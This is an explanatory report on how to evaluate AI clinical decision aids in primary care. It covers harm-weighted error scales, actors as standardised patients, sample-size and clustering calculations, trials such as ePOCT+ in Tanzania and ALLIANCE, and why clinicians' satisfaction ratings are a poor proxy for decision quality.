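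Few physicians could estimate such a figure from scratch, because it combines the chance of each consequence with its length and severity, so the researchers gave them reference errors for comparison. The scale has nine fixed points, from zero to 23 years of healthy life for adults and 28 years for children. The physician imagined the patient receiving the health worker's plan and chose the two neighbouring points between which the harm fell. A second screen described both points in detail, and the physician moved a slider between them.

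Physicians on the research team had calculated the reference values beforehand. For an antibiotic that a child did not need, they used four published figures:

- 23% of children who take antibiotics get diarrhoea from them.
- The diarrhoea lasts four days on average.
- Moderate diarrhoea lowers quality of life by 18.8%.
- Taking a daily medicine and worrying about it lowers quality of life by 4.9%.

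The paper doesn't print the sum, but this one reproduces its result:

0.23 × 4 days × (0.188 + 0.049) = 0.22 days, or about 5 hours

This version counts the burden of taking medicine only for children who get diarrhoea. If every child bore that burden for a five-day course, the loss would be about 10 hours. Neither figure includes antibiotic resistance, which is a major reason to avoid needless antibiotics but mostly harms people other than the child treated.

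The most heavily weighted error on the children's scale is failing to give the correct antibiotics for septic shock, a life-threatening collapse of the circulation caused by infection. The researchers started from a death rate of 12.2% and assumed that it would be about five times as high, or 61.6%, without the correct drugs, an increase of 49.4 percentage points. A five-year-old in Nigeria can expect 57 more healthy years, so the expected loss is 0.494 × 57, or about 28 healthy years. One such error counts as much as giving antibiotics unnecessarily about 49,000 times.

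With a range this wide, a few catastrophic errors largely determine the average. The unassisted plans in Kano led to an average loss of about 1,018 hours of healthy life per patient, or six weeks. The average loss was 147 hours smaller with the assisted plans, but the standard error was 353 hours, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Detecting a true difference of 147 hours would take roughly 20,000 patients instead of 450. The researchers had expected this problem, so they also turned the scale into two yes-or-no measures: whether a plan was as harmful as the worst 5% of unassisted plans, and whether the assisted plan led to less lost healthy time than the unassisted one.

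The scale is inexpensive because it requires trained physicians but no follow-up of patients. But physicians still have to use judgement when applying the fixed points, and the on-site physicians and academic reviewers in Kano disagreed even though they used the same scale. Physicians also seem to struggle to express small changes in risk. When they saw a risk of permanent harm in both of a patient's plans, they always rated it equally likely in both. An aid that halved a small risk of death could therefore appear to have no benefit.

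### Actors with a known condition

A standardised patient is a person trained to present the same condition to many clinicians, who don't know which of their patients is acting. *Can patients improve the quality of care they receive?*, a study in Senegal, used eight healthy men trained to play a patient with tuberculosis. The researchers chose slim men without a "healthy glow", gave them a medical check-up and had them rehearse for two weeks. The script covered the patient's medical history and answers to a long list of possible questions. After a visit, standardised patients usually fill in a checklist of what the clinician asked, examined, advised and prescribed.

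Using actors as standardised patients avoids several problems with graded notes. The evaluator knows the correct diagnosis because the researchers wrote the case, and every clinician sees the same patient. Because the actor reports what the clinician did, a fuller note can't improve the clinician's result. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* (Kwan, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) describes a visit in Nairobi in which the clinician mistook a heart attack for pneumonia, gave antibiotics and did not give aspirin. The clinician's note would have described a consistent treatment for pneumonia, so someone grading only the note could have missed the error.

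For *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, researchers had actors describe diabetes symptoms to clinicians at 97 visits in rural China. The clinicians completed only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations. When they gave a diagnosis, it was diabetes 80% of the time, but only 34% of the treatment plans were fully correct. They gave a drug at 44 visits, including 17 where the researchers classed a drug as harmful.

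Clinicians at township health centres recognised diabetes far more often than those at village clinics (94% against 66%), but treated it correctly only slightly more often (37% against 30%). The second difference could be due to chance. An AI decision aid that improved diagnosis could likewise leave treatment almost unchanged, so an evaluation that uses actors as patients should measure both.

Such a study can also be fairly small, because the outcome is common. If clinicians treat 34% of cases correctly without an aid, about 145 visits in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, provided each clinician sees only one actor. Most of the expense is in preparing the cases and training the actors. Kwan and colleagues report that each visit after that is relatively cheap, and that a large study costs about the same as, or less than, one using other methods.

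The main weakness of using actors is that they can portray only some conditions. They can't show an injury, a pregnancy or a measurable fever, which rules out many ordinary visits in Kano and Nairobi. Researchers have not yet validated the method for repeated visits to the same clinician, which long-term diabetes care would require. Actors also give clear histories, while real patients may be confused or contradict themselves, so an aid that works from the clinician's note may give better advice for actors than for real patients.

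Two studies of AI decision aids used simulated patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians interviewed patients played by a language model, which spoke aloud, answered only the physicians' questions and did not volunteer a diagnosis. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain and planned treatment with AI assistance. The physicians in both studies knew they were taking part in research. Neither study sent an actor unannounced into a working clinic, which would test whether a busy clinician opens the aid and acts on its advice.

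### What counts as a bad outcome

Patients have many different conditions and few come to serious harm, so researchers often combine several events into one composite outcome. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial at Penda Health, treatment failure combined events ranging from return visits to deaths.

Collecting such an outcome takes a lot of work. If a patient did not answer the phone, research assistants called again every day. Two physicians judged each event from summaries that concealed whether the clinician had used the aid, and a third decided when they could not agree.

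A composite outcome gives its parts equal weight, and the mildest events are usually the most common. The analysis at Penda included 196 treatment failures, but only 31 patients died or were hospitalized (14 with the aid and 17 without it), so most of the failures were less serious. An aid that prevented two deaths but caused three extra return visits would have made the composite worse.

Some events used to measure harm can also be signs of good care. If an aid prompts a clinician to recognise severe pneumonia and refer the child, hospital admissions rise. A mother who brings her child back because the clinician told her to is following good advice. To account for this in a trial in Tanzania, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, separately counted return visits that the clinician had not proposed,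 and distinguished hospital admissions on a clinician's referral from later admissions without one.

### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients depends on how common the event is and how large a change the evaluator wants to detect. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard formula is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of patients in each group, p₁ is the share who have the event without the aid, and p₂ is the share who have it with the aid. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

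If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and the aid lowers this to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients in each group. That is more than twice the size of the trial at Penda.

The formula assumes that patients are independent of each other, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The statistical correction, called the design effect, is

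Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between patients of the same clinician. With 90 patients per clinician and an assumed correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01, or 1.89. The trial then needs about 20,400 patients in each group, or 40,800 in total, and more than 450 clinicians. Two follow-up calls per patient would mean over 80,000 completed calls.

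The correlation must be assumed until someone measures it. Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.004 in recovery among children at the same health facility. If that figure also held for clinicians, the trial would need about 14,600 patients in each group instead of 20,400.

Rarer events require far more patients. This table gives the number needed to detect a fall of one quarter, before any correction for clustering.

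| Event, with its rate without the aid | Patients per group | Expected events without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Child not recovering within 7 days, Tanzania (3.8%) | 5,600 | 212 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days, Kenya (2.0%) | 10,800 | 216 |
| Hospital admission or death within 14 days, Kenya (0.37%) | 60,000 | 219 |
| Death within 7 days, Tanzania (0.08%) | 287,000 | 220 |

The last column hardly changes because most of a trial's information about an event comes from the patients who have it. The comparison group therefore needs about 220 events, however rare the event is, so an event that is ten times rarer requires about ten times as many patients.

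After the first safety review of the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, PATH hired two outside academics to calculate how many more patients the trial would need to measure serious events as well. They estimated from simulations that it would need more than 100,000, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### Trials that measured prescribing and recovery together

The Tanzanian trial tested ePOCT+, a set of rules on a tablet that guides clinicians through the care of a sick child. ePOCT+ is an older kind of tool than a language-model aid, but the trial is a good example of how to evaluate one. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 20 health facilities to use ePOCT+ and 20 to continue with usual care, and enrolled 44,306 consultations over 11 months.

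The researchers chose two main outcomes. The first was whether the child received an antibiotic at the first visit, because most antibiotics given to children in such clinics are unnecessary. The second was clinical failure by day seven, which meant the child's carer reported either that the child was neither cured nor better, or that the child had an unscheduled hospital admission. To show that children did no worse on this second outcome with ePOCT+, the researchers decided in advance that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk had to be below 1.3. Relative risk is the failure rate with ePOCT+ divided by the rate without it.

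Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of visits with ePOCT+ and 70.1% without it. Clinical failure rates were almost the same, at 3.7% with ePOCT+ and 3.8% without it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.97 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.10), which rules out more than about four extra failures per 1,000 children. There were 9 deaths with ePOCT+ and 11 without it.

Prescribing fell while recovery was no different, which shows that clinicians had been prescribing many antibiotics that did not help children recover. Measuring only recovery would have suggested that the tool made no difference. The fall in prescribing, without the recovery data, could have meant that clinicians were withholding antibiotics from children who needed them.

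The main figures cover only visits with complete records, and clinicians did not use the tool at about a quarter of visits in the ePOCT+ facilities. When the researchers assumed that all of those children had received an antibiotic, the reduction was still 34 percentage points. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a June 2026 review, reports that observers also sat in on 225 consultations in each group. They recorded antibiotics at 37% of visits with ePOCT+ and 76% without it, and judged antibiotic prescribing appropriate at 82% and 51% of visits, respectively, so the improvement also appeared outside the clinicians' own records.

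The trial can't show how much of this was due to the software, because the facilities with ePOCT+ also received a blood test for inflammation, a haemoglobin test, a device for measuring blood oxygen, and regular mentoring with data on their own prescribing. To isolate the software's effect, an evaluator would have to give the tests and mentoring to both groups.

In a later study in Rwanda, *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) divided 32 health centres into two groups by geography rather than at random. With ePOCT+, antibiotic prescribing was again much lower (24.5% against 70.5%) and recovery was no worse, but hospital admissions were about twice as common. When the comparison centres adopted ePOCT+ five months later, their admissions did not rise. Kulinkina and colleagues suspect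 that the first group had sicker patients from the start, which is plausible, but random assignment would have made such an imbalance less likely. In the randomised Tanzanian trial, unreferred admissions after the day of the visit were 0.4% in both groups.

An aid can also improve patients' health enough for a trial to detect. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a trial of an earlier version of ePOCT+ in 3,739 feverish children. Clinical failure was 43% lower than with another electronic algorithm, and antibiotic prescribing was 11% rather than 30%.

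*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which AI read electrocardiograms and warned physicians about those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them. The difference was mainly among patients the AI classed as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. This trial could measure deaths because they were more than 50 times as common as among the Tanzanian children. The researchers also assigned individual patients to the groups, which avoids most of the loss from clustering.

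Few trials of language-model aids have measured patients' health so far. The only language-model aid in the same review was tested on written cases with 50 physicians, whose typical reasoning score was 76% with it and 74% without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a language model in care, but the chatbot helps patients move from primary care to a specialist and does not advise on treatment plans. The trial at Penda therefore remains the main evidence on whether advice from a language model improves the health of primary care patients.

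### Whether to judge an aid by events or decisions

Agweyu and colleagues say it is an open question which main outcome should be used to evaluate a general-purpose aid in primary care. They regard hospital admission and death as the most meaningful measures, but these events are too rare for most trials. Measures for a single disease are easier to study but miss most of what the aid does.

One answer is to judge the aid by what clinicians do. *Management Practices and Quality of Care*, a study of private healthcare in Tanzania, measures clinicians' actions because they are the most direct measure of behaviour and a clinic has more control over them than over patients' survival. Some benefits of better decisions, such as slower growth of antibiotic resistance, also never appear among the patients in a trial.

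Decisions that score better may not improve patients' health. In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) compared different designs of decision support in 66 trials. Some designs, such as giving advice automatically instead of on request, made clinicians follow recommendations more often, but the design made little or no difference to patients' outcomes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only 15 of the trials had a yes-or-no measure of patients' health and 43 of the 66 had a high risk of bias. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that following more recommendations makes patients healthier.

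The objection is weaker when earlier research has established how a decision affects patients. Suppose an aid raises the share of children with malaria who get the right drug from 70% to 80%. A trial could detect this increase with about 290 infected children in each group, ignoring clustering. The reference value in Kano is 11 weeks of healthy life lost per untreated case, so treating ten more children per 100 would gain them about two years in total. This estimate holds only if the children take the tablets and benefit as much as those in the earlier research.

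Measuring decisions can require a large trial. Clinicians have strong prescribing habits, and Tan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.3 for antibiotic prescribing within the same facility. If the correlation were as high within clinicians, a trial with 90 patients per clinician would have a design effect of almost 28. Detecting a fall in prescribing from 70% to 60% would then take about 9,800 patients and 109 clinicians in each group. Adding patients per clinician would hardly help, but recording each clinician's prescribing before the trial would, because the evaluator could then adjust for their habits.

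Evaluators of a general-purpose aid must also choose which decisions to assess. Kwan and colleagues warn that quality rankings can change with the weight given to each part of a combined score. Weighting decisions by healthy time lost is less arbitrary than counting them equally, but a few rare, deadly errors could then determine the result, as they did for the average in Kano.

For most trials of such aids in primary care, the better main outcomes are a few common decisions with a proven effect on health, named in advance and reported separately. Patients' health should then be a safety check, as in Tanzania. Even that check needs a large trial. If treatment fails for 2.0% of patients and the aid makes no difference, ruling out a rise to 2.6% takes about 8,500 patients in each group before any correction for clustering. On a hospital ward where several patients in every hundred die, deaths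 can be the main outcome.

If a health system plans to introduce an aid everywhere, it can study rare events during the rollout. Kulinkina and colleagues introduced ePOCT+ in stages because governments usually introduce new programmes that way. If the health system randomly selects which clinics go first, the clinics still waiting form a fair comparison group, and the system can follow far more patients than a separate trial could.

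## Deciding when clinicians' opinion can stand in for decision quality

Evaluators would save a lot of time and money if high ratings from clinicians were enough to show that an AI decision aid improves care. Drug researchers have the same incentive to use a proxy, because a blood test can show a change years before a difference in heart attacks appears. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials use a proxy as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. Statisticians have developed tests for whether a proxy can replace the outcome it stands for, and these tests also apply to clinicians' opinion.

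### What makes a proxy valid

A companion guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, defines a proxy as valid if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome that matters. A correlation between the proxy and the outcome in individual people is not enough.

Hormone replacement therapy shows why. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, and the therapy lowers cholesterol, so physicians long assumed it would protect women's hearts after menopause. In a randomised trial, it increased cardiac events. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) suggests that the hormones did harm through another mechanism, perhaps by making blood clot more easily. Cholesterol could therefore predict who was more likely to have heart disease without predicting the effect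 of this treatment.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he wanted a test for an effect on the proxy to serve equally well as a test for an effect on the true outcome. His main criterion can be written as

P(outcome | proxy, treatment) = P(outcome | proxy)

A proxy meets the criterion if, once we know a person's value on it, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help us predict their outcome. Cholesterol fails as a proxy for hormone therapy because, if two women have the same cholesterol, the one taking hormones is at greater risk. For a decision aid, the criterion is demanding because visits rated 4 out of 5 must contain equally good decisions whichever aid the clinician used.

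Statisticians later developed a test that uses many trials. They calculate the treatment's effect on the proxy and on the outcome in each trial, then check whether trials with larger effects on one also had larger effects on the other. They report the strength of this relationship as a trial-level R², which runs from 0 (the proxy predicts nothing) to 1 (it predicts perfectly). A combined analysis of randomised trials provides this kind of evidence for blood pressure by relating changes in blood pressure to changes in mortality. Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the proxy that would justify concluding that the treatment affects the outcome.

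No comparable set of trials seems to exist for clinicians' opinion of AI decision aids. Even if the aids' effects on opinion and on decision quality had a true correlation of 0.7 across trials, the standard formula shows that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 14 trials, and more if each trial's estimates are imprecise. Clinicians without the aid would also have to answer the same questions as those with it, which evaluators rarely arrange.

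### Two invented tools that ratings put in the wrong order

Suppose that clinicians' ratings reflect two things: how much a tool improves their decisions, and how much it improves what they can see for themselves, such as fuller notes and shorter visits. A simple model is

R = 3 + 0.05 × D + 0.2 × V

R is the rating from 1 to 5. D is the number of additional patients per 100 who get the right treatment because of the tool, and V is a score from 0 to 10 for the tool's visible comforts. Tool A, which gives plain, useful advice, has a V of 1, and Tool B, which writes attractive notes, has a V of 7. Three clinicians use each tool, and some benefit more than others.

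| Clinician | Additional patients treated correctly, per 100 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, first clinician | 4 | 3.4 |
| Tool A, second clinician | 8 | 3.6 |
| Tool A, third clinician | 12 | 3.8 |
| Tool B, first clinician | −4 | 4.2 |
| Tool B, second clinician | 0 | 4.4 |
| Tool B, third clinician | 4 | 4.6 |

Among the users of each tool, ratings have a correlation of 1 with decision quality, so an evaluator who studied only one tool would conclude that clinicians judge decision quality very well. But Tool B gets a higher average rating than Tool A, 4.4 against 3.6, even though Tool A helps eight in every hundred patients and Tool B has no benefit on average.

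The ratings fail Prentice's criterion because the same rating predicts different outcomes for the two tools. By the formula, a rating of 4.0 would mean 16 more patients per 100 treated correctly with Tool A and 8 fewer with Tool B. Baker and Kramer make the same point with a graph in which the proxy and the true outcome lie on a straight line within each treatment group, but the two groups have different lines. Between the groups, the proxy falls while the true outcome rises.

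The ratings would put the two tools in the right order if both had the same visible comforts. They would also do so if clinicians gave decision quality enough weight to offset any difference in comforts, but clinicians can only weigh improvements they notice.

### An experiment on preference and performance

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people decide better with the AI they prefer. Participants judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each of 24 plates of food. Some had no help, some saw a simulated AI's answer, and 65 saw the answer with an explanation. For half the plates, the explanation was a set of pictures of similar plates, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI gave the wrong answer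 for a quarter of the plates.

| Measure | Similar pictures | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Participants who trusted it more | 35% | 65% |
| Participants who found it more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most participants preferred the ingredient list, but it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people skipped the check and accepted the answer because checking a list takes more effort than comparing pictures. The team repeated the experiment with nearly the same setup and got the same main results.

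The damage was limited because the AI was usually right. Over all 24 plates, the two kinds of explanation led to about 74% and 73% correct decisions, which is no real difference. Taking the table's figures at face value, the ingredient list would be the better choice for an AI that is right more than about 83% of the time. In medicine, the choice would also have to take into account how much harm each missed mistake does.

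Participants' opinions also agreed with the quality of their decisions in one comparison. Those who saw explanations of either kind found the AI more helpful than those who saw only its answers (3.78 against 3.26 out of 5), and they made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Opinions can therefore reflect one improvement in decisions but not another, even in the same group of people.

The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide instead of deciding for themselves, and 62% preferred the similar pictures. This is a reason to distrust opinions that clinicians form during a demonstration, when they are studying the aid itself and have no patient to treat.

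The participants were paid online workers, and clinicians know far more about medicine than most people know about the fat in a plate of food. But clinicians also struggle with flawed advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study led by Sarah Jabbour in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw systematically biased AI predictions, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

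A newer experiment found the opposite mismatch, in which decisions improved but people's reports did not. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling 272 participants how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases did improve them, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but participants did not report understanding the system any better. An evaluator who relied on those reports would have rejected the design that improved decisions. Understanding is different from satisfaction, but both depend on people noticing a change in their own judgement.

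### When opinion is most likely to mislead

Clinicians can't correct their opinion of an aid if they never learn what happened to the patient. In Kano, the health workers rated the advice before the laboratory results were available, and they did not treat the patients themselves. In ordinary primary care, a patient who recovers doesn't come back, and one who gets worse may go to a different clinic. When a child's cold clears up after an unnecessary antibiotic, the prescription even seems to have been right. Wang's results fit this explanation, since a record of how the AI had performed helped people, and such a record partly replaces the experience that clinicians lack.

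Clinicians' opinion also misleads when a tool improves something more visible than the decision. A clear example is ALLIANCE, a randomised trial in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model aid that European regulators had cleared for sale. The others could use anything except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah.

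| Measure | With the aid | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct leading diagnosis before looking anything up | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The first row comes from Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The aid saved almost two minutes a case but did not make the leading diagnosis more accurate, and the difference for the top three diagnoses could be due to chance. More than 80% of the physicians with the aid said they would use it again, about two-thirds called it trustworthy, and they rated the quality of the support much higher than the other group rated theirs. Their approval was reasonable, since a tool that gets the same result in half the time is worth having, but it was not evidence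 of better diagnoses.

ALLIANCE does not rule out that the aid improves diagnosis. The percentages imply about 120 answers in each group, so the 95% interval for the difference in the accuracy of leading diagnoses runs from roughly 14 points worse to 10 points better with the aid. Working alone, the aid got only a third of the cases right, which limited how much it could help. In an earlier trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than students without one and than the model alone. Students may have had more to gain than physicians.

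Advice can make clinicians more confident whether or not it is right. In ALLIANCE, physicians' average confidence in their diagnosis rose from 39% to 57% with the aid, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so their overconfidence grew from 17 points to 24. Physicians without the aid showed the same pattern, so the cause may be looking things up in general rather than using AI. In both cases, clinicians' feeling surer of a decision is weak evidence that the decision was better. Explanations can similarly raise trust in a model whether or not the model deserves it. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations hid the bias.

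Clinicians' opinion is also harder to rely on when an aid's benefit lies in rare cases. In the Kenyan trial at Penda Health, about 0.37% of patients without the aid died or went to hospital within 14 days. If an aid prevented a quarter of these events, it would prevent about one for every 1,100 patients, and the average clinical officer in the trial saw about 94. Only about one officer in 12 would have had such a patient, and that officer would have seen only that the patient went home and recovered. All 12 would have formed their opinion from the aid's advice on common complaints such as colds and back pain.

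Rare harms are just as hard to see. Baker and Kramer describe a trial in which the drug finasteride reduced the number of men with prostate cancer but increased the share of cancers that were high-grade. A decision aid could likewise remove many trivial errors and add a few dangerous ones, and clinicians would probably notice only that their plans needed fewer corrections.

Finally, clinicians may approve of extra tests because the tests reassure them, while the patient or insurer pays and someone else draws the blood. Sperl-Hillen, Rossom and colleagues (2019), in *Priorities Wizard*, note that some earlier decision aids led clinicians to test cholesterol and blood sugar more often without improving control of either. In Kano, the workers praised an aid that led them to order many more anaemia tests for one additional case. According to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate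 Outcomes*, a valid proxy has to capture the full net effect of an intervention, and a clinician's rating can't include expense or work that the clinician never sees.

These conditions also suggest when opinion is a fair guide. Suppose an aid advises clinicians on resetting a dislocated shoulder. The clinician sees within minutes whether the method worked, the problem is the same each time, and failure means more work for the clinician as well as pain for the patient. After treating 20 shoulders, a clinician can judge the advice fairly well, but their opinion would be a much weaker guide if the aid advised on which tired patients to test for anaemia.

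### What 65 trials of prescribing aids can tell us

*Computerized clinical decision support systems for drug prescribing and management* (Hemens, Holbrook and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 65 randomised trials of older, rule-based aids. The reviewers expected the aids that users liked better to show more benefit. Care improved in 37 of the 59 trials that measured it, and patients' health improved in six of 29. But only 15 trials reported users' satisfaction, and at least half the users answered the survey in only eight of them. The reviewers concluded that they had too little information to relate satisfaction to results.

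The review gives enough detail to match those eight surveys with the trials' results. An aid counts as having improved care or health if at least half of the relevant measures were significantly better.

| Aid | Users' opinion | Care improved | Patients' health improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost alerts for sleeping pills | Favourable | Yes | Not measured |
| Advice on type 2 diabetes | Favourable | Yes | Yes |
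| Reminders to prescribe a heart failure drug | Favourable | Yes | No |
| Reminders for diabetes and heart disease | Favourable | No | Not measured |
| Prompts to help surgical patients stop smoking | Favourable | Yes | Not measured |
| Alerts about allergies, drug interactions and costs | Favourable | Not measured | No |
| Advice on blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol | Could not or would not use it | Not measured | No |
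| Alerts suggesting the cheapest drug | Could not or would not use it | No | Not measured |

Four of the five well-liked aids with a result for care improved it, but care improved in 63% of all the trials that measured it. At that rate, four or more of five aids would improve care nearly 40% of the time even if liking made no difference. The improvement in patients' health came from a trial with only 30 patients. As expected, neither of the two aids that users could not or would not use showed a benefit, though two cases are weak evidence.

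Well-documented cases of clinicians disliking an aid that improved care are hard to find, perhaps because clinics switch off unpopular aids before anyone measures their effect. The nearest case in the review is a system that warned about drugs that can harm an unborn child. It reduced the dispensing of these drugs to pregnant patients, but the researchers stopped the trial early because about 40% of the alerts were clinically inappropriate. Users had good reason to find the system irritating, but the review contains no survey of what they thought. The similar pictures in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment are another partial example, since people liked them less but caught more errors with them.

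### A well-liked aid that improved care

Priorities Wizard is a rule-based aid that HealthPartners, a health care organisation in Minnesota, introduced in 2006. It reads the patient's electronic record and ranks the treatments that would benefit that patient most. For example, it may put quitting smoking first for a man whose risk of a heart attack or stroke would fall most if he quit. Staff print one page for the clinician and another for the patient just before the visit.

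In surveys with high response rates, 94% of clinicians said they would recommend the aid to colleagues, and 98% believed it helped control their patients' risk factors for heart disease. Randomised trials confirmed this belief. The aid improved control of blood sugar and blood pressure in patients with diabetes, and it lowered the estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by 2.3 percentage points in high-risk adults without diabetes. Sperl-Hillen and colleagues, who developed the aid, call the clinical effect relatively modest. The ten-year risk is itself a proxy, calculated from measurements such as blood pressure, but those measurements have much stronger evidence behind them than a satisfaction score does.

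Opinion and results may have agreed because clinicians could see whether the aid helped. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure come back, and the clinician can see from the next reading whether the treatment is working. The aid also deals with common conditions, so clinicians have many chances to notice a benefit. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. The clinics with the aid also recorded diagnoses more completely and billed at higher levels, which may have added to its popularity.

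However, the example does not make clinicians' opinion a valid proxy for decision quality. Health workers in Kano reported better care at 95% of visits. A reader who saw only that figure and the 98% from Minnesota could not have told which aid was helping patients.

### The argument that unliked tools go unused

One good reason to evaluate aids by satisfaction is that an aid clinicians refuse to open helps nobody, however good its advice. For the same reason, a bad rating is more informative than a good one. If clinicians say that an aid is too slow to use when patients are waiting, it will probably fail, but an enthusiastic rating doesn't show whether it improves anything.

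The benefit to patients depends on two quantities:

Benefit per 100 visits = share of visits where clinicians use the aid × improvement per 100 visits where they use it

An aid that clinicians use at 80% of visits has no benefit if it doesn't improve their decisions. An aid that they use at only 30% of visits, but that corrects 10 decisions per 100 of those visits, corrects 3 decisions per 100 visits overall. If an aid makes decisions slightly worse, the harm grows with use. Satisfaction can help predict how often clinicians will use an aid, but it can't replace measuring how the aid affects their decisions.

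An evaluator does not need a survey to measure use, because the software can count how often clinicians open it. Use also depends on more than whether clinicians like the software. In one trial in Hemens and colleagues' review, advice on cholesterol improved the treatment general practitioners gave when it appeared automatically, but not when they had to request it. Clinicians use Priorities Wizard at 71% to 77% of the visits it is meant for, and paying them to use it made no difference. Sperl-Hillen and colleagues attribute this rate of use to support from clinic leaders and regular reports to managers on how often each clinician uses it. A manager with an effective but unpopular aid can therefore improve its design and the way staff receive its advice before giving up on it.

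### What official standards ask for

DECIDE-AI is an international guideline from 2022 for reporting the first, small studies of an AI decision aid with real patients. Researchers who follow it should report how easy the aid was to use, but also who the users were and how they were trained, how often they agreed with the aid and why they departed from its advice, and any errors and risks to patients. The guideline doesn't set a standard for an aid to pass or fail, and early studies are usually too small to measure an aid's effect on patients' health. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes the study of SHAKED, the emergency department aid whose use fell over four weeks, as a stage 1 DECIDE-AI evaluation.

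The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments and technologies to pay for, first published standards for digital tools in 2018. It asked for more evidence where a tool could do more harm, and accepted professional opinion as enough only where the risk was low. Covington's *NICE adopts evidence standards for the development and assessment of digital health* (2018) explains that tools in the lowest tier needed, at minimum, a plausible way of working that professionals in the field considered useful and relevant. Tools that diagnose or treat needed at least a good experimental or quasi-experimental study that compared patients' outcomes, according to Healthcare Economist.

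NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), whose tiers were revised in 2022, now puts software that helps with diagnosis or guides the next test or treatment in tier C, the highest. The framework is voluntary, so a hospital can still buy an aid based on a satisfaction survey. Regulators' approval doesn't establish that an aid improves decisions either, since Prof. Valmed had its European certificate before ALLIANCE found no gain in accuracy.

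Weir and Taylor report that NICE also requires anyone who relies on a proxy of any kind to provide evidence of its relationship with the final outcome and to quantify the uncertainty. According to NICE's statistical guidance, an association among individual patients is not sufficient, especially if it comes from a single trial. By that standard, a correlation between clinicians' ratings and the quality of their decisions in one study of one aid would not justify using ratings to judge the next aid.

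### Choosing outcomes for six clinics

A hypothetical network of six clinics and 24 clinical officers has been offered a language-model aid for a year, and its managers want to know whether to pay for it. They have a few thousand dollars and one part-time physician to help with the evaluation.

The network is too small to study treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome that Agweyu and colleagues used in Kenya, because such failures are rare. It needs a decision that officers make often and often get wrong, and whose effect on patients has already been studied. The network chooses antibiotic prescribing for children with a cough or cold, because its officers prescribe antibiotics at 60% of these visits. In the Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+, clinicians cut antibiotic prescribing by two-thirds and children recovered just as well, though the clinics also received blood tests and mentoring.

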